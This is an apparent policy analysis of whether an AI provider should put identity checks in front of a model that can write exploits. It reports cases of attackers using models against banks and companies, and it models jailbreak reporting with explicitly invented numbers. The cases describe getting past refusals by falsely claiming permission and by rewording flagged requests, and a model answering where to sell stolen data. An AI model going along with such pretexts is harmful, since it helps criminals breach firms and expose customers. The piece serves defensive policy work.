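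The security firm CrowdStrike described a case in which an attacker broke into several South Korean financial firms between late September and early October and stole customer data. Shinhan Bank reported a breach affecting 25,000 people, and Yegaram Savings Bank reported one affecting 40,000. Coker (2026) explains in *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* that the attacker used ARTEX, an open-source framework from China, to find weaknesses. ARTEX ran mainly on the Chinese model DeepSeek v4.1-flash.

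The attacker also used commercial products. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) reports that the attacker ran two more models, GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, through Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, and asked Claude where to sell stolen Korean data. It isn't certain which model answered, because the other models were running in the same tool.

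If Anthropic had turned the attacker away, the break-ins would probably have happened anyway, since the attacker used ARTEX and DeepSeek for most of the work. Finding buyers might have been harder. An identity check could still have helped the police. In one session the attacker asked for help with a résumé and gave an age, a university and a home city that CrowdStrike thinks are probably real, so they might have submitted a real passport too.

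Other attackers still prefer closed models. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker of modest skill who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. He told the models he had permission to test the systems. In more than 1,000 sessions they flagged ten violations, and each time he reworded the request and carried on. Uren thinks the hacker could now do this on his own computer with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model. But the hacker chose closed models, presumably because they were better or easier to use, and a barrier might have denied him that advantage.

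### Whether restriction backfires

Uren concludes that keeping dangerous models from criminals is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should focus on securing computer systems. Several other writers at least partly agree.

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that access controls fail once capable models are widely available. An attacker who tries thousands of targets makes money even if most attempts fail, so he doesn't need the best model. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) adds that small models on a local computer can now do well at hacking tasks that until recently required the best closed models.

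Attackers who use open models also avoid rate limits and bans. Eric Loui, an analyst at CrowdStrike, said the models' safeguards are easy to overcome, and that an attacker who is refused can start a new session and try again. In one attack on an Argentine healthcare organisation, an AI agent with only basic instructions found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes.

Restriction could even make matters worse if, as Gomes argues, it moves people to places where nobody is watching. He cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that staff were using public AI tools their organisation had prohibited. The survey concerns office workers rather than criminals, but it shows that a ban doesn't end demand. Gomes concedes that people determined to avoid oversight would leave even if they had affordable, monitored access.

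A provider can easily mistake this movement for success. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models. If 100 criminals leave Claude for DeepSeek, Anthropic's records show 100 fewer criminals, whether or not fewer people are harmed.

Supporters of barriers reply that the best closed models are still months ahead. AISI found that, on 70 narrow security tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. In October, Lee and Barry (2026) used a different index and put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

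The gap varies widely between tests. In July, British and American government testers gave Moonshot's Kimi K3 an overall score of 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for top US models, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. In November, the evaluation company Vals found a DeepSeek model only slightly behind OpenAI's restricted security model, as K-News' *DeepSeek почти сравнялась с секретной моделью OpenAI в тестах на кибервзлом* (2026) reports. An attacker's choice of model depends on the task, so a provider can't judge how useful its barrier is from a single average gap.

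A lead of several months over open-weight models limits how much misuse a barrier can prevent. Suppose a new model makes 30 extra break-ins a month possible, and open-weight models catch up after six months. Even a perfect barrier then prevents at most 180 break-ins, however long the provider keeps it. It can prevent more only if defenders use those six months to fix the weaknesses that the next open-weight model would have found.

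New closed models can also widen the gap again. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that on 1 December the NCSC announced "a significant step up in cyber capability", after two AI models solved AISI's hardest hacking test. Supporters of restriction therefore have the better argument about whatever only the newest models can do, though critics have the better one about routine break-ins through old weaknesses.

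A provider can estimate the share for its own model. It could take a sample of attacks from accounts it has banned, rebuild the targets on an isolated network, and have staff repeat the attacks with the best open-weight model and a free framework. If the staff complete 60 of 100, 60% is a reasonable first estimate of the share that would happen anyway. The true share may be lower, because some criminals couldn't set up the open model or wouldn't bother. It will probably rise as open models improve.

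### Three options for one provider

Suppose a company is about to sell a model that can write working exploits, and it fears that criminals will use the model to break into other companies. It is considering three options:

- **Open sign-up.** Anyone with an email address and a phone number can use the whole model, which refuses only requests that are plainly criminal.
- **Checks for all.** Every user must show a document and take a selfie.
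- **Mixed.** Sign-up stays open, but the public model also refuses to write exploits. Users who want exploits must pass the identity check.

Every number that follows is invented. With open sign-up, criminals would carry out 400 break-ins a year using answers the model gives without a jailbreak, and 60% of these would have happened anyway. The model also has 40 serious jailbreaks. On average, hostile users would find each one once a year, and honest testers would report each one three times a year. The company fixes a jailbreak as soon as a tester reports it. If hostile users find it first, they use it for ten break-ins, 60% of which would also have happened anyway.

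Defenders use the model too, and a check turns some of them away. The remaining assumptions are:

| | Open sign-up | Checks for all | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary misuse left | 100% | 50% | 65% |
| Hostile searching for jailbreaks left | 100% | 70% | 125% |
| Honest reporting left | 100% | 30% | 95% |
| Break-ins that defenders no longer prevent | 0 | 35 | 10 |

An identity check for all users stops more casual misusers than committed searchers, who can buy or steal an identity. Under the mixed option, hostile searching rises by a quarter, because criminals who won't show an identity document have to jailbreak the public model to get an exploit. Most hobbyists can carry on as before.

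Under checks for all, for example, testers would send an average of 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 reports of each jailbreak a year. The chance that nobody reports a given jailbreak is e^(−0.9), or 41%, which leaves about 16 of the 40 unreported. Hostile users would find each jailbreak an average of 0.7 times a year, so if anyone finds it, the chance that hostile users are first is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.9), or 44%. The chance that anyone finds it within the year is 1 − e^(−1.6), or 80%. The chance that hostile users find it first within the year is the product of these two, 35%, which amounts to 14 of the 40.

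| Result after one year | Open sign-up | Checks for all | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra break-ins from ordinary misuse | 160 | 80 | 104 |
| Jailbreaks that hostile users find first | 10 | 14 | 12 |
| Extra break-ins from those jailbreaks | 39 | 56 | 48 |
| Break-ins that defenders no longer prevent | 0 | 35 | 10 |
| Total | 199 | 171 | 162 |
| Prevented, compared with open sign-up | – | 28 | 37 |
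| Jailbreaks that no tester reports | 2 | 16 | 2 |

The mixed option prevents the most break-ins and leaves only slightly more jailbreaks unreported than open sign-up. Its selectivity is 0.76, compared with 0.43 for checks for all. Both figures are below 1, so on jailbreaks alone the company would do best with no check. The checks are worth having here only because they reduce ordinary misuse. In step four, then, the company should compare selectivity only among barriers that stop a worthwhile amount of ordinary misuse.

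The calculation probably makes checks for all look better than it should. It assumes ten break-ins per jailbreak under every option, but a jailbreak stays open longer when there are fewer testers. The average wait for an honest report is four months with open sign-up and more than 13 months with checks for all.

### Changing the two least certain numbers

The company knows least about the share of break-ins that would happen anyway and the share of honest reporting that would continue if everyone had to pass a check. The next table varies both. Each cell gives the best option and, in brackets, how many break-ins it prevents compared with open sign-up.

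| Would happen anyway | 15% of reporting survives | 30% survives | 60% survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Mixed (85) | Checks for all (92) | Checks for all (121) |
| 60% | Mixed (37) | Mixed (37) | Checks for all (43) |
| 80% | Mixed (14) | Mixed (14) | Mixed (14) |
| 95% | Open sign-up (0) | Open sign-up (0) | Open sign-up (0) |

If 30% of honest reporting survives, checks for all are best when fewer than about 38% of the break-ins would happen anyway. The mixed option is best between about 38% and 92%, and open sign-up is best above that. If the share of break-ins that would happen anyway stays at 60%, checks for all become better than the mixed option once more than about 46% of honest reporting survives.

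A company that can't narrow these ranges has a reason to choose the mixed option. Where that option isn't the best, it trails the best by fewer than eight break-ins, except in the top right cell, where it trails by 37. A company should check everyone if it believes that its model is far ahead of every substitute and that most testers would show a passport.

The table also shows the benefit of a separate access route for testers. Suppose a law obliges the company to check everyone, and the company sets up a route for testers that raises the share of reports that survive from 30% to 60%. Checks for all would then prevent 43 break-ins instead of 28. The route has to accept people without documents, or it won't bring back the testers lost to the check. It also mustn't make hostile searching easier, so the company could give pseudonymous testers a test version that hides the model's answers, and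 limit their flagged attempts.

The same route would add much less under the mixed option, because 95% of honest reporting continues without it. It would still protect testers from bans.

### What to monitor and when to review

The company should start recording the following measures some months before the barrier goes up, so that it has something to compare them with.

| Measure | Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation |
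|---|---|---|
| Confirmed reports per thousand users | Falls when the barrier goes up | The model has many new users who never test anything |
| Share of reports from unverified people | Falls towards zero | Regular testers have verified their identity |
| Time from release to first outside report | Grows from one model to the next | Newer models are harder to break |
| Duplicate reports | Become rare | Faster repairs leave less time for a second finder |
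| Abandoned sign-ups | Jump at the identity step | Criminals and idle visitors leave there too |
| Misuse by verified accounts | As common as among unverified accounts | Verified users do more work that looks like an attack |

The company can rule out some of the innocent explanations by having its own staff test every model for the same number of hours. If outside reports fall by half but the staff find as many new jailbreaks as before, the model hasn't become safer, and the barrier is the likelier cause. If the staff also find fewer, reports may have fallen because the model is safer.

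Duplicate reports can also show roughly how many jailbreaks nobody has reported. Ecologists estimate how many species they have missed from how many they saw exactly once and exactly twice, and the same formula works here:

unreported ≈ (number reported once)² / (2 × number reported twice)

With checks for all, the invented company would expect about 15 jailbreaks with one report and seven with two. The formula gives 225 / 14, or about 16, which matches the earlier table. With open sign-up, the company would expect six jailbreaks with one report and nine with two, and the formula gives two. The formula works this well only because the example assumes that every jailbreak is equally easy to find. When some are harder to find than others, the estimate is usually too low.

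Once the company repairs a jailbreak, nobody can find it again, so the company will have few second reports to count. It could keep an unrepaired copy of the model for registered testers and use only their reports for the estimate.

The review date should depend mainly on the substitutes. Suppose the share of break-ins that would happen anyway starts at 60% and rises by five percentage points a month as open-weight models improve. In the seventh month it would pass 92%, the point at which the mixed option starts to do more harm than good. With the measured gap at about four to seven months, an annual review would be too late. The company could review the barrier every three months and whenever an open-weight model completes most of its sample attacks. It is safer to have the check lapse unless somebody renews it, because otherwise nobody has much reason to propose removing it.

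### A rollout that measures both effects

The company could replace several of its guesses with measurements by introducing the identity check for some users before others. It should keep the check on exploit writing for everyone, because a mistake there could hurt many people, and randomise only whether new users must verify their identity to use the ordinary model. It could then compare the mixed option with checks for all.

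A computer would assign each new user to one of two groups before the sign-up page appears. Only the first group would see the identity check. People who abandon sign-up would still be counted in their group. After several months, the provider would compare how many confirmed reports and how much misuse came from each group.

To measure misuse, reviewers would read a random sample of conversations from both groups without knowing which group each came from. They would also look for abandoned attempts to find jailbreaks, which would show how much hostile searching the check prevents.

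The trial needs a lot of users, because few people report jailbreaks. Suppose each group has 500,000 people, and the company receives 50 confirmed reports from the group without the check and 15 from the group with it. The best estimate is that the check reduces reporting to 30% of its usual rate, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 17% to 53%. In the example the choice changes at about 46%, which is inside that interval, so this result wouldn't show which choice is better. With four times as many people in each group and the same rates of reporting, the interval would narrow to between about 22% and 40%.

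Hostile users could spoil the comparison by signing up repeatedly until they land in the group without the check. The company can make this harder by assigning people according to their phone number or payment card, so that anyone who signs up again with the same one returns to the same group. But anyone who buys another phone number gets another chance. If many do, misuse will shift from the group with the check to the group without it, and the check will look more effective than it is. The company should watch total misuse across both groups and look for links between abandoned sign-ups and accounts opened soon afterwards.

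Testers also influence each other. If a member of the second group posts a jailbreak on Discord, members of the first may report it as their own. The company can reduce this problem by introducing the check a few countries at a time, in random order. With 24 countries, for example, it could start with six and add six more every two months, so that all would have the check after six months. Until then, it would compare countries that have the check with countries that don't, so a new model that attracts more testers would affect both sides of the comparison.

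Under this design, users can still pretend to be in another country, and online communities cross borders. There are also only twenty-four countries, compared with a million people, so one busy group of jailbreakers in one country could distort the result. A company with enough new users should probably randomise individuals first, and use the staggered design if it finds that jailbreaks or hostile users are moving between the groups.

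Neither design can measure the share of break-ins that would happen anyway, because the company can't see what people do after it turns them away. The company needs evidence from victims and investigators to estimate that share, such as CrowdStrike's account of which models the Korean attacker used. Security firms could help by recording, for each AI-assisted break-in they investigate, which model the attacker used, how he got access to it, and whether he had tried another provider first.
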